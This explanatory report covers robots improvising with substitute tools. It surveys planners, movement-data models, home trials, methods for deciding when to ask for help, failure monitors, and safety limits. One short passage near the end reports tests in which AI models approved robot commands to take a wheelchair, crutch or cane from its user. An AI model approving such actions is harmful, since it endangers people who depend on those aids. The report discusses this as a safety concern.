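Google has replaced the planner twice since then, with version 1.6 in April (Google DeepMind, 2026) and version 2 on 30 July. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner that processes continuous video and can work out the next step while the robot is still moving. It can also retry a failed step without restarting the whole job. Google released a new VLA on the same day, and *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. In one demonstration, the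 planner directs Spot to fetch a snack by calling the robot's own navigation and arm controls.

A robot may not need a VLA between the planner and its skills. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected a general VLM directly to a Unitree G1 humanoid. They used OpenAI's Astra, but engineers can swap in another VLM. The VLM can call skills for walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking an object out of it. Each skill sends its outcome back to the VLM, which then chooses the next action.

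Before its first task, the humanoid explores the room and records images, distances and its own positions. Astra uses these to build a 3D copy of the kitchen in a simulator. The stored images also help the robot find things that are out of sight. In one demonstration, a person says they have forgotten their medicine and asks the robot to fetch it and throw out a spoiled carton. The VLM uses the images to identify which drawer holds the medicine. The robot opens the drawer with its right hand, gives the person the medicine and then discards the carton with its left hand.

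In the other demonstration, the robot gathers coffee bags on the kitchen island and throws away old milk and juice cartons. The researchers had not trained it on that kitchen. The demonstrations on the project page show that the robot managed each task at least once, but not how often it would succeed. The robot is also slow at some of these tasks. The video of it taking an object from a drawer plays at 14 times normal speed and then at 4 times. As with the Gemini tasks, the robot never has to use one object in place of another.

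### Revising the plan after a failed action

If the hammer slid over the top of the carton, RoboTool's program would carry on as if the carton had moved. It could look up the carton's position, but GPT-4 would not be used again, so the arm might reach towards a point it cannot get to. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that RoboTool makes plans but does not supervise their execution.

HomeBody can correct a failure at two levels. A skill can retry by itself, as when the robot misses a drawer handle, lines up again and hooks it. If that doesn't work, the VLM can choose a different action or go somewhere else. A VLA can sometimes recover too. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a humanoid drops a water bottle from its right hand and the bottle lands near its left. The VLA, which writes out its reasoning between movements, then writes an instruction to pick up the bottle with the left hand.

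When an attempt with an improvised tool fails, the robot also has to decide whether the tool or the grip was at fault. A planner that has observed the attempt might be able to tell, but neither the Gemini tests nor the HomeBody demonstrations involved substitute tools, so they don't show whether it can.

### Why a sensible plan can still fail

A plan can name the right object and the right steps and still put things in the wrong place. The RoboTool project page, which accompanies *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Models* by Xu, Huang and colleagues, lists a run in which the quadruped correctly chose the surfboard but tried to push it to the wrong target, the centre of the other sofa. Sometimes the plan itself changes the geometry. In another run, the arm moved the strip of paper before using the stick, although the can had to be on the paper first. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes,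 but they still depend on their measurements. If the depth camera puts the back of the carton three centimetres too close, the hammer comes down on the carton even when every calculation is correct.

The robot may also lack the skills to carry out the plan. RoboTool had no skill called "hook" or "pull", but its arm could open and close its gripper and move to a position. That was enough to pull a carton by holding a hammer behind it and moving the gripper backwards. HomeBody's skills are higher-level. Its placing skill moves a held object to the point where the hand should release it, and none of the skills on the project page pushes one object with another. Astra might well suggest sweeping the blocks with the book, but the robot would need a new skill to do it.

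Designers therefore have to compromise when choosing skills. Small skills such as "move the gripper here" allow unusual uses, but the planner has to get many positions right, which is why RoboTool did so badly without its Calculator. A larger skill such as opening a drawer can correct its own small errors, but its designers have already decided what it is for. Sending a VLA instructions in ordinary language avoids a fixed list of skills, although the VLA may not be able to follow every instruction.

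A robot may also fail to detect its own mistakes because a camera doesn't have a clear enough view. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives the example of moving a pack of biscuits from a basket to a shelf, where no single camera shows whether the robot has succeeded. A model that takes too long to judge an image may also give an answer that is out of date.

Google's latest figures suggest that judging progress is still difficult. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 correctly classified 57.4% of frames when it had to choose among five levels of progress, from just started to nearly finished, which was better than the other models they tested. It did better at finding the moment when something happens, such as when a cup is full enough to stop pouring, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of one second hardly matters when a robot is putting a book on a table, but it can be enough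 to overfill a cup. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

### What a language model gives up compared with task and motion planning

Task and motion planning can also produce inventive uses of tools. Xu and colleagues cite research from 2018 in which such a planner used a hook to fetch a longer hook, then used that one to reach a ball. But somebody first had to describe the problem formally, including what each action does and when it is possible. The search also takes longer as the number of objects and steps grows. RoboTool accepts a description in ordinary language, and nobody has to specify that a surfboard can serve as a bridge.

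In return, task and motion planning checks feasibility as it searches, so it rejects any plan that breaks a rule in its model of the robot and the room. A language model does not offer that assurance. RoboTool gave GPT-4 the robot's limits as text, yet in one failed run GPT-4 produced a plan that had the quadruped try to climb onto the sofa without using the boxes. A planner with the maximum climbing height as a constraint would have rejected that plan.

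This assurance depends on how accurate the planner's model of the world is. If the model represents the sofa as a rigid block, the planner will approve a climb in which the robot loses its balance on the soft cushion and falls.

Xu and colleagues describe RoboTool as more flexible and efficient than traditional task and motion planning. The way it takes instructions shows its flexibility, but they did not directly test whether it is more efficient. All four systems they compared it with used a language model to write code, and three were RoboTool with parts removed. A classical planner might have solved some of the six tasks more reliably once an engineer had specified them formally, but that could have taken hours.

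Engineers can combine the two by having a language model propose the steps and a geometric planner check them. RoboTool did a little of this. When the quadruped had to walk somewhere, its walking skill searched for a path around obstacles, but only after GPT-4 had fixed the order of the steps, so a blocked path could not lead to a different plan. To handle the book lying with its spine against the wall, the geometric planner would have to report the problem to the language model, which would then have to revise its steps.

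## Do robots trained on movement data improvise without an explicit plan?

RoboTool wrote out its plan in words and code before the arm moved. A robot might also improvise without such a plan, by drawing directly on what it has learned from recordings of movement. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026), from the robotics company Generalist, describes a case very like the broken brush, in which a robot that had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush did the same with a banana.

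GEN-1.5 resembles a vision-language-action model (VLA). It receives images, language and other sensor readings, including the position of the robot's body, and keeps up to 30 seconds of video in memory. Generalist trained the model for more than eight months on recordings of physical work in homes, warehouses and factories, and tracked its progress by how well it predicted the next action.

### A demonstration as a prompt

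To prompt the model, a person does the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, such as twisting the lid off a jar. This takes 3 to 12 seconds. Someone then drags the recording of sensor data and movements into the model's 30-second memory. A 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds for what the robot itself sees and does. The model continues from the demonstration, and if the prompt works, the robot opens the jar in front of it.

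The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. As eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* points out, the learning doesn't last, so the robot would need the demonstration again next time.

Generalist did not train the model to follow demonstrations. The training recordings were continuous, so the sudden jump from a demonstration to a different scene was new to the model. The company isn't sure why prompting works. It suggests, among other explanations, that the model may have learned to detect and continue the repeated cycles common in physical work, such as packing one box after another.

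Generalist also tried training the model briefly on each task. Each training step slightly adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on a sample of demonstrations. The table lists these results separately from those for a single demonstration, and all of the results come from Generalist itself.

| Test | Data for the task | Training steps | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration as a prompt | 3 to 12 seconds | 0 | 59% on average over ten tasks |
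| Minimal training | 1 minute | 1 | 66.5% on one task |
| Brief training | 5 minutes, or about 50 demonstrations | 10 | 83% on average over ten tasks |
| Banana or dustpan in place of the brush | 5 minutes of sweeping with a brush | Not stated | Example videos, with no success rate |

The ten tasks were short and simple, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet. Generalist calls the 59% modest and acknowledges that skills from a single demonstration are more brittle than trained ones. According to Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva*, Wired journalists who watched the robots work also noticed the inconsistency, although their observation was not an independent measurement.

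Ten training steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, which Generalist takes to mean that the training slightly rearranges knowledge the model already has. A small change in weights can greatly affect behaviour, but 50 demonstrations would be very few for learning to grasp from scratch. Wallstreetcn's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* similarly argues that a few seconds of demonstration in a prompt can show the robot what to do now, but cannot teach it how to grasp and control objects. The 59% and the 83% therefore seem to measure mainly how quickly the model can apply existing abilities to a new task. They don't show how often it can replace one tool with another.

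### The banana and the dustpan

Generalist got the tool results from a model it had fine-tuned (trained a little further) on five minutes of people brushing a block into a bowl. The company then gave the robot other objects. The robot swept with the banana much as it had with the brush. Wallstreetcn describes it laying the banana crosswise against the table and pushing the block along bit by bit.

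With the dustpan, the robot changed its approach. It got the block onto the pan (according to Wallstreetcn, by pushing it with the other hand), then lifted the pan and tipped the block into the bowl. None of the demonstrations had included this, and nobody gave the robot instructions in words.

Generalist's text gives neither a success rate nor a number of attempts for either object. The company could have published the same video even if the banana had worked only once in fifty attempts. Chip.pl's *Rewolucja w robotyce?* (2026) lists sweeping among the ten tasks behind the 83% average, but that average doesn't show how the robot did with a different tool. Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* also notes that the company's announcement on X presented no independent validation.

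Even taken at face value, neither result is a complete case of improvisation. The robot put the banana to a new use but swept with its old movement, and a model that ignored what the gripper was holding might have done the same. With the dustpan, the robot moved differently, which rules out that explanation. But people ordinarily push dirt onto a dustpan and tip it into a bin, so the robot was using the dustpan in nearly the usual way.

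The robot also didn't have to choose the banana from a table of objects, which was the problem Thosar's system addressed. But it found a grip and a movement that worked without anyone programming a sweeping motion for bananas. For a robot that has just been handed a hardback book, that ability is more useful than being able to choose an object.

### What the search of the training data can rule out

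Generalist ran a language search over 1,891,392 scenes for similar episodes in the training data and found that the nearest examples were not much like the task. It concludes that, to the best of its knowledge, the training data contains no dustpan used in this way.

A search of this kind would probably find a scene labelled "scooping a block into a bowl with a dustpan", but it could easily miss the same movement inside a longer scene labelled "cleaning the workshop". Xataka reports that Generalist trained its models on more than half a million hours of physical interaction. If the 1.9 million scenes cover all of that, they average about 16 minutes each, and a short description of 16 minutes of work will leave out most of the movements. If the scenes are much shorter, the search covered only part of the data.

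The search is even worse at ruling out similar movements with other objects. Someone who scrapes chopped onions onto a knife blade and drops them into a pan makes much the same movement as the robot did with the dustpan. So does someone who slides a spatula under a biscuit and tips it onto a plate. A search for dustpans or blocks might miss both. The search therefore makes it less likely that the model copied a particular episode, but it can't show that the movement was new to the model.

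### Has the model learned the goal?

Chip.pl takes the tool results as a sign that the model understands the aim of the task and isn't merely imitating movements. On this reading, the model learned from five minutes of sweeping that the block should end up in the bowl, and it produced whatever movement would get it there. Generalist similarly describes the model as using different strategies "for the same goal".

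The model may instead be recombining movements that are common in its training data. On this reading, the robot pushes when there is a long object near a block, and lifts and tips when the block is on a flat pan. It gets the block into the bowl because people in the recordings usually finish such movements over a container. Generalist described something close to this when it announced the previous model, GEN-1. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model could "connect ideas from different places" to solve new problems.

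GEN-1.5 can join movements together. When Generalist put two separate demonstrations in the model's memory, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out of it, the robot did both in sequence. It added the repositioning and regrasping in between, which neither demonstration contained.

Some of the other behaviour that Generalist reports fits recombination better than a learned goal. Models that had learned only to put one block in one bowl sometimes sorted blocks by colour. A robot that had to remove paper covering its bowl sometimes put the paper back on top afterwards, which the goal did not require. People often tidy up in recordings of their work, so both the sorting and the replacing could be habits from pretraining. Generalist also found that improvisation is stronger after fewer training steps on the task, presumably because the model stays closer to its original training.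 That would be odd if the improvisation came mainly from learning the new task's goal, although a single step might be enough to teach a simple goal.

The two readings can both be partly true, because a model could represent the goal and still reach it only by joining familiar movements. The readings predict different behavior when the familiar movement for an object will not achieve the goal, but none of the examples Generalist describes tests that case.

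### An experiment that could separate the two readings

Researchers could fine-tune several copies of the model to brush a block off the edge of a table into a bowl below, then give each copy an ordinary dustpan and one with the floor cut out, leaving only the rim and handle. Lifting the cut-out pan would leave the block on the table, but dragging its rim would still push the block over the edge. A model guided by the goal should therefore push with the cut-out pan, while one that repeats a familiar sequence of movements when given a dustpan should try to lift and tip it.

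The researchers would count the robot's first movement separately from its later corrections. If the robot lifts the cut-out pan, leaves the block behind and then pushes, it has responded to feedback. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the goal guided the robot's first choice. The researchers would also need to train another copy directly on pushing with the cut-out pan, to check that the robot can do it.

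A further test would keep the tool but change the goal. Some copies of the model would learn to brush the block up to a strip of tape and leave it there, with the bowl still in place. If these copies tipped the block into the bowl when given an ordinary dustpan, the dustpan would be causing the behaviour. The researchers should also give the dustpan to a model with no sweeping practice. If that robot lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl too, the five minutes of sweeping could hardly be the source of the goal.

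Twenty attempts with each pan might be enough to detect a large difference. If the robot pushed first in 16 of 20 attempts with the cut-out pan and 4 of 20 with the ordinary one, that gap would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. But pushing is common in the training data, so success with one altered tool wouldn't be conclusive. The goal reading would be much more convincing if the robot's choice of movement kept matching what each tool could do across a dozen tools, including some printed in shapes nobody has used before.

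### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure, which makes humanoid robots, has published much fuller counts for a different ability, doing chores in homes where it had collected no data. On 17 September 2026 it announced Helix 2.5, a model it tested on three chores in 30 such homes. The company first trained the model on Index, which Figure's *Introducing Index* describes as a dataset of physical behaviour gathered directly from people through an app. It then trained a separate version for each chore on examples from other places.

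Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that Figure set aside the toys, towels and bedding before the experiments began, and that an AI model and human reviewers checked that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores. Figure kept each version of the model fixed across all 30 homes. The robot got no partial credit, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

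Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a model that had the same design and chore training but had not trained on Index. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026) gives the counts from Figure's chart.

| Chore | Without training on Index | With training on Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels and putting them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
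| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| **All three** | **35 of 420 (8%)** | **237 of 420 (56%)** |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%. The difference between the two models is far too large to be due to chance. The strict scoring makes the robot look less capable with single objects than it probably is. If each of 14 toys had the same independent chance of success, that chance would have to be about 94% for the robot to clear the whole room 40% of the time.

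These numbers come from the company, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed. Figure also cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

The trials measure how well a robot can apply a learned chore to new rooms and objects. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, uses "generalising" in this sense, describing it as "doing work in unseen places" (Adcock, 2026). But the robot used every object for its ordinary purpose. It folded towels and put toys in a basket, and it never had to find a substitute for anything missing.

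Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, advises against assuming that a robot's abilities transfer unless a demonstration explicitly shows that they do. Figure has shown transfer between homes and reported counts, while Generalist has shown some transfer between tools but reported no counts. Figure could test tool substitution with much the same set-up by removing the basket and leaving a saucepan, a pillowcase and an empty drawer within reach.

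## When should a robot improvise, ask for help or stop?

A robot that can sweep up blocks with a book has to decide whether to do that, ask someone for help, order a new brush if it has permission to buy one, or leave the blocks where they are. One way to choose is to work out the expected loss for each option and take the lowest. The expected loss is the time an option takes, plus the chance of failure times the loss from failure, plus the chance of damage times the loss from damage.

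For the broken brush, failure means the blocks stay on the table. Damage means something ends up worse than before, for example if the book scratches the tabletop. The figures below are illustrative.

| Option | Time | Failure | Damage | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep with the book, 3% chance of damage | 2 | 20% × 5 = 1 | 3% × 200 = 6 | **9** |
| Sweep with the book, 0.2% chance of damage | 2 | 20% × 5 = 1 | 0.2% × 200 = 0.4 | **3.4** |
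| Ask a person, including their time | | | | **4** |
| Stop and leave the blocks until later | | | | **7** |

The robot should ask for help if sweeping has a 3% chance of causing damage, and sweep if the chance is only 0.2%. At 0.5%, the two options are equally good. If nobody is around to answer, stopping, with a penalty of 7, is better than a risky sweep, with a penalty of 9. Stopping does little harm here because the blocks can wait, but it would do far more if the robot were holding a pan of hot oil. Some uses are so dangerous that they should always be banned, regardless of the calculated penalties.

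The decision is difficult because it depends on small probabilities that the robot can rarely measure. If the true chance of damage were 3% per sweep, the robot could still complete 100 sweeps without damage about 5% of the time. To show with similar confidence that the chance is below 0.5%, it would need about 600 sweeps without damage. A robot sweeping with a book for the first time has no such record, so it has to estimate the risk another way.

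### KnowNo and the decision to ask

A language model gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and a robot could treat that probability as its confidence in a plan. But long sentences get lower probabilities than short ones, and models are often confident when they are wrong. In *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025), a small model that had not yet trained on the task gave high confidence to a wrong action on every test question.

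Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) addressed both problems in *Robots That Ask For Help* with a system called KnowNo. The language model first proposes four next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is right. Its confidence in each option is the probability it gives to that option's letter, so the length of the option's wording no longer affects the result.

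KnowNo corrects for overconfidence with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases. The researchers collected 400 calibration cases and labelled the right answer in each, which took 1.5 to 4 hours. Each case's score is one minus the model's confidence in the right answer. These scores, sorted from lowest to highest, show how much the model tends to underrate correct answers.

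Suppose the user wants the robot to be right 85% of the time. The threshold comes from the 341st of the 400 scores, because 341 is 85% of 401, rounded up. If that score is 0.88, the robot keeps every option with a model confidence of at least 12%. A new case that resembles the old ones is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the robot has at least an 85% chance of keeping the right answer. Ren and colleagues set a slightly stricter threshold to allow for an unlucky set of calibration cases.

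The robot acts if only one option remains and asks for help if several do. For the brush, the model might assign a 70% probability to sweeping with the book, 15% to pushing with the bare handle, 8% to the sponge, 4% to the paper and 3% to something else. The book and the handle both pass the 12% threshold, so the robot asks which to use. If the user accepted more errors, raising the threshold to 20%, only the book would remain and the robot would sweep with it. For a plan with several steps, KnowNo scores each calibration case by its least confident step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

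The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is poor, because a worse model leaves more options and the robot asks for help more often. In a test of planning alone, GPT-3.5 still met the 85% target but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM-2L.

Ren and colleagues also tested KnowNo on physical robots. In one test, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target of 75%. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen followed ambiguous instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when one of the two bowls was metal, with a target of 85%. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options from highest to lowest confidence until their combined confidence passes a set level. The researchers tuned it to match KnowNo's planning accuracy in simulation.

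| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 50 trials | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help less often, with about the same success rate, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. In the kitchen, it planned correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because its guarantee does not cover failures in carrying out a plan. The guarantee also depends on the text describing the scene correctly and on people answering faithfully.

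Another limitation is that KnowNo controls how often the robot is wrong but treats all errors alike, so choosing the wrong snack counts the same as putting the metal bowl in the microwave. A robot could meet its 85% target and still do expensive damage in some of the other 15% of cases.

### Asking less, and asking for the right kind of help

Newer systems are designed to ask fewer questions or to account for the robot's physical abilities. Wang and colleagues trained the language model to leave fewer options while keeping the right one. With a 95% target, it asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% for a model with ordinary training. The share of missions it planned without any help rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. The missions took place in a simple grid world where the robot chose among six actions, such as turning left or picking something up.

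Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped the assumption that the robot can do whatever it plans. Their system samples ten possible movements from the robot's learned controller. A second model predicts the result of each, and a VLM describes the results in words and compares them with the instruction. Conformal prediction then narrows the options, which also include "none of the above". If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks someone to take over the controls, then learns from the correction.

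On a real arm, people had to intervene in 6% of steps when the robot was placing a cup and 5% when it was inserting a block, counting each question as one step. When a person watched and stepped in at will, the figures were 10% and 6%. The "none of the above" option is particularly useful for a robot with a broken brush because it lets the robot recognise that none of its usual movements will work. The robot then asks for help, but it would need another system to think of using the book.

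### Why the guarantee weakens when a robot improvises

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case could just as well have been one of the calibration cases. This assumption usually fails when a robot improvises. If all 400 calibration cases involved intact tools, they provide little information about how often the model is wrong when it proposes sweeping with a book.

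The assumption may not hold even in ordinary work. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that it is less plausible when decisions follow one another. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changed surroundings can break it.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives a limit on how much the guarantee can weaken, based on how far the new mix of situations differs from the old one. Suppose a robot has an 85% guarantee and one in ten situations is of a kind it never saw in calibration. Even if it fails in all of those, it will still succeed about 76.5% of the time overall. That average doesn't help the owner of the broken brush, because there is no guarantee for the unfamiliar tenth. The paper also suggests watching for a gradual build-up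 of unusual cases as a sign that conditions have changed, but a single broken brush is too little to reveal a build-up.

There is some evidence that a guarantee can still hold after a mild change. Wang and colleagues kept the threshold from their original grid world and tested the planner in a smaller one with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The planner still got 98.1% of 80 missions right, with help at 6% of steps. But the kinds of mission were the same, so the test was closer to fetching a new object than to using one in a new way.

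Calibrating on improvisation itself might be a better remedy. Researchers could collect several hundred situations with missing tools and label the acceptable substitutes, much as Thosar did for 22. The guarantee would then apply to new situations drawn from the same mix, although someone would have to decide what counts as a typical broken tool.

### Detecting a failure while it happens

Since the robot can't rely on its judgement beforehand, it also needs to notice when a sweep is going wrong. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that estimates whether an attempt is failing from a VLA's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while choosing a movement. The researchers trained it on successful and failed attempts at several tasks. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, two versions of the detector averaged 81 to 82 on tasks from training and 77 to 78 on new ones.

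Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, built a monitor using only successful demonstrations. It uses a VLA's activations to estimate how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm when this exceeds the expected amount by more than a threshold. For example, if a sweep normally takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10, so an estimate of 80% means the robot is well behind.

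In simulation, this monitor scored 0.91 overall and 0.90 on new tasks, where 0.5 is chance. A rival monitor that looked for unusual activations fell from 0.90 to 0.63 on new tasks. But the first monitor's alarms often came late. With the threshold set so that 5% of successful attempts caused a false alarm, it had caught 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end. A robot may still have time to retry a sweep after such a late alarm, but it is often too late to keep a mug from breaking.

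On a real arm, the monitor scored 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy and 0.26, worse than chance, for pouring coffee beans without spilling them. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a spill can happen at random during a normal-looking movement and takes up only a small part of the image. When they trained the monitor on other tasks instead, it scored 0.84 for pouring. With only 20 attempts per task, neither score for pouring is very reliable.

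Conformal prediction can also set the alarm threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) explains that this guarantees a limit on false alarms during successful attempts, but not on how many failures the detector misses. The guarantee may not hold when the robot improvises a tool. Sweeping with a book will probably be slower than sweeping with a brush, so a monitor calibrated to the brush's pace might stop a sweep that is going well.

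If an action could cause irreversible damage, the warning has to come before the robot moves. *ReAP* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts the outcome of a proposed action and checks the prediction for signs of failure. This allows someone to intervene in time, provided that the model can predict the results of improvised tool use, such as using a book as a brush.

### The cost of asking too often

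The robot shouldn't ask for help every time, because questions can disrupt what people are doing. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) recounts an experiment in which people working at a computer were slower, more anxious and more prone to errors when interrupted in the middle of a task than at a natural break. So the 4 units for asking about the brush might be 2 if the person is making tea and 10 if they are on the phone.

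*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) has the robot ask a question only when its uncertainty about what the person wants exceeds a threshold representing the burden of interrupting. The threshold is high just after a question and then falls steadily. Uncertainty is measured on a scale that reaches 1 when every possibility is equally likely. For two possibilities at 90% and 10%, it is about 0.47, so if the threshold starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.3, the robot will wait at first and ask later. The rule limits repeated questions, but it ignores how serious a mistake would be, so a 10% chance of breaking a cup counts the same as a 10% chance of fetching the wrong one.

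The timing of a robot's requests for help also matters. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robots that asked an expert when they were uncertain did better than robots that asked just as often but at random times. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot on past records to predict when help is likely to be useful, because people sometimes make things worse.

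Asking for help too rarely can also leave a robot stuck. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) compared a robot system that could request help with one that only revised its own plans. After failing to grasp or detect an object, the system that could not request help did not recover, and its work stalled.

### Trying gently first

The robot can often learn more from a small trial than from a question. Suppose the 3% chance of damage in the brush example comes from not knowing how hard the varnish is. The varnish has a 10% chance of being soft, with a 28.2% risk of damage from sweeping, and a 90% chance of being hard, with a 0.2% risk. The robot could press the book lightly on a corner of the table, drag it a centimetre and look for a mark.

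If the trial costs 0.2 units and always gives the right answer, the robot will sweep nine times out of ten, at a cost of 3.4, and otherwise ask, at a cost of 4. The expected total, including the trial, is 3.66, compared with 4 for asking straight away. But if the trial itself has a 0.5% chance of causing the same damage, the expected total rises by one unit to 4.66, and asking straight away is better. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if it is much less likely to cause damage than the job itself.

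*Sensorless strain-bounded grasping of fruit* (Shuto and Vasconcellos Vargas, 2026) shows how a robot can increase its grip force safely. The gripper has to hold tomatoes firmly enough to carry them without bruising them, but it can't see how ripe they are. It first squeezes as if the tomato were the softest it might meet. It then cautiously estimates the stiffness from how far the tomato gives and squeezes up to 20% harder, for at most eight steps.

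The safe force is the permitted compression times the stiffness times the width. For a 3-centimetre fruit with a compression limit of 1.25% and a minimum stiffness of 4,000 newtons per metre, the first squeeze stops at 1.5 newtons. If the fruit turns out to be twice as stiff, the gripper can gradually increase the force to nearly 3 newtons.

In simulation, the gentle method carried 92% of objects within its working range and damaged 0.3%. Gripping with a fixed force of 5 newtons carried 94% but damaged 65%. With real cherry tomatoes, the gentle method marked 1 of 10 and a fixed force marked 8 of 10. But with medium tomatoes, both methods marked 3 of 6. The gentle method's extra squeezes took about 10 seconds in simulation.

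The method depends on someone knowing how soft the softest object could be. When Shuto and Vasconcellos Vargas set that minimum stiffness 50% too high, damage to the softest objects rose to 91%, because the first squeeze was already too hard. A farm can measure its ripest tomatoes, but a robot looking for a substitute tool may squeeze an object whose stiffness nobody has measured.

A trial should also be easy to undo. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controls a robot that has to fit an object into a hole. The robot pushes lightly, and when it senses resistance, it pulls back, which relieves the pressure, and tries another angle. By contrast, a robot that pierces a sponge to see whether it will hold a handle can't undo the damage.

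Some trials are harder to classify. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes the model loosening its grip on a lifted object to find out how hard it is. The object began to slip, and the robot had to tighten its grip before it could judge the hardness. A robot testing a wine glass this way would do better to hold it a centimetre above a cushion, so that the glass is less likely to break if it falls.

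## What keeps an improvised use of an object safe?

Any substitute carries some risk, because it may be exposed to a load, temperature, chemical or kind of contact that its maker never planned for. A yoghurt tub's maker, for example, chose the plastic for keeping yoghurt in a fridge, and probably nobody has tested it with a strong cleaner. A quick trial can reveal some problems, such as whether a book leaves a mark when dragged a centimetre across a table, but it can't show whether the tub will still hold bleach next week.

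A table knife may fit the slot of a screw, for example, but its blade is thin and bends when it twists. If it slips out while the robot arm is pressing on it, the arm lurches forward with a blade in its gripper. The tub remains dangerous after the robot has filled it, because someone may mistake the bleach for food, and it shouldn't hold food again even once emptied. A robot that checked only whether the bleach stayed in the tub would count the job as a success despite these dangers.

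The substitute may also belong to someone or be needed elsewhere. A walking cane makes a good hook, but its owner may need it to cross the room. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* describes tests in which AI models overwhelmingly approved a command for a robot to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane from its user. People who rely on these aids compared taking one away to breaking their leg. The tests don't show how often a robot would borrow a cane unprompted, but a model that approves a command to take one is unlikely to rule out borrowing it.

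A robot can't tell from a camera image who owns an object. A household could set aside a drawer of things that the robot may use freely and have it ask before taking anything else. Asking matters most when the robot would use the object up, contaminate it or keep it for a long time. For example, the hardback can go back on the shelf after the sweep, but a sponge with a brush handle through it is no longer much use for washing up.

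### What each safeguard can catch

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together help prevent accidents. Some of these safeguards are physical, such as limits on force. Others are semantic, meaning they depend on knowing what objects are and what people do with them. For example, a soft toy doesn't belong on a hot stove, and a robot should keep a wine glass upright (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*).

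| Safeguard | What it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Force and speed limits | An arm that pushes a stuck screw too hard | A sharp tip, which cuts at low force |
| Collision avoidance | An arm that swings towards a person | A long tool, if the software tracks only the arm |
| Rules about object use | Bleach in a food container, if a rule forbids it | A use that nobody thought to forbid |
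| A model that judges the proposed action | A dangerous use that no rule mentions | A hidden crack, or plastic that softens slowly |
| Human approval | A cane that its owner needs | A chemical hazard that the person doesn't know about |

A limit on force does not limit pressure, which can vary greatly with the contact area. Suppose the robot may press with up to 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two litres of water. The edge of a book, 20 centimetres long and 2 millimetres thick, spreads that force over 400 square millimetres. A knife tip may concentrate it on a tenth of a square millimetre, which makes the pressure 4,000 times higher. A limit that is safe for a bare gripper may therefore be far too high when the gripper is holding a knife.

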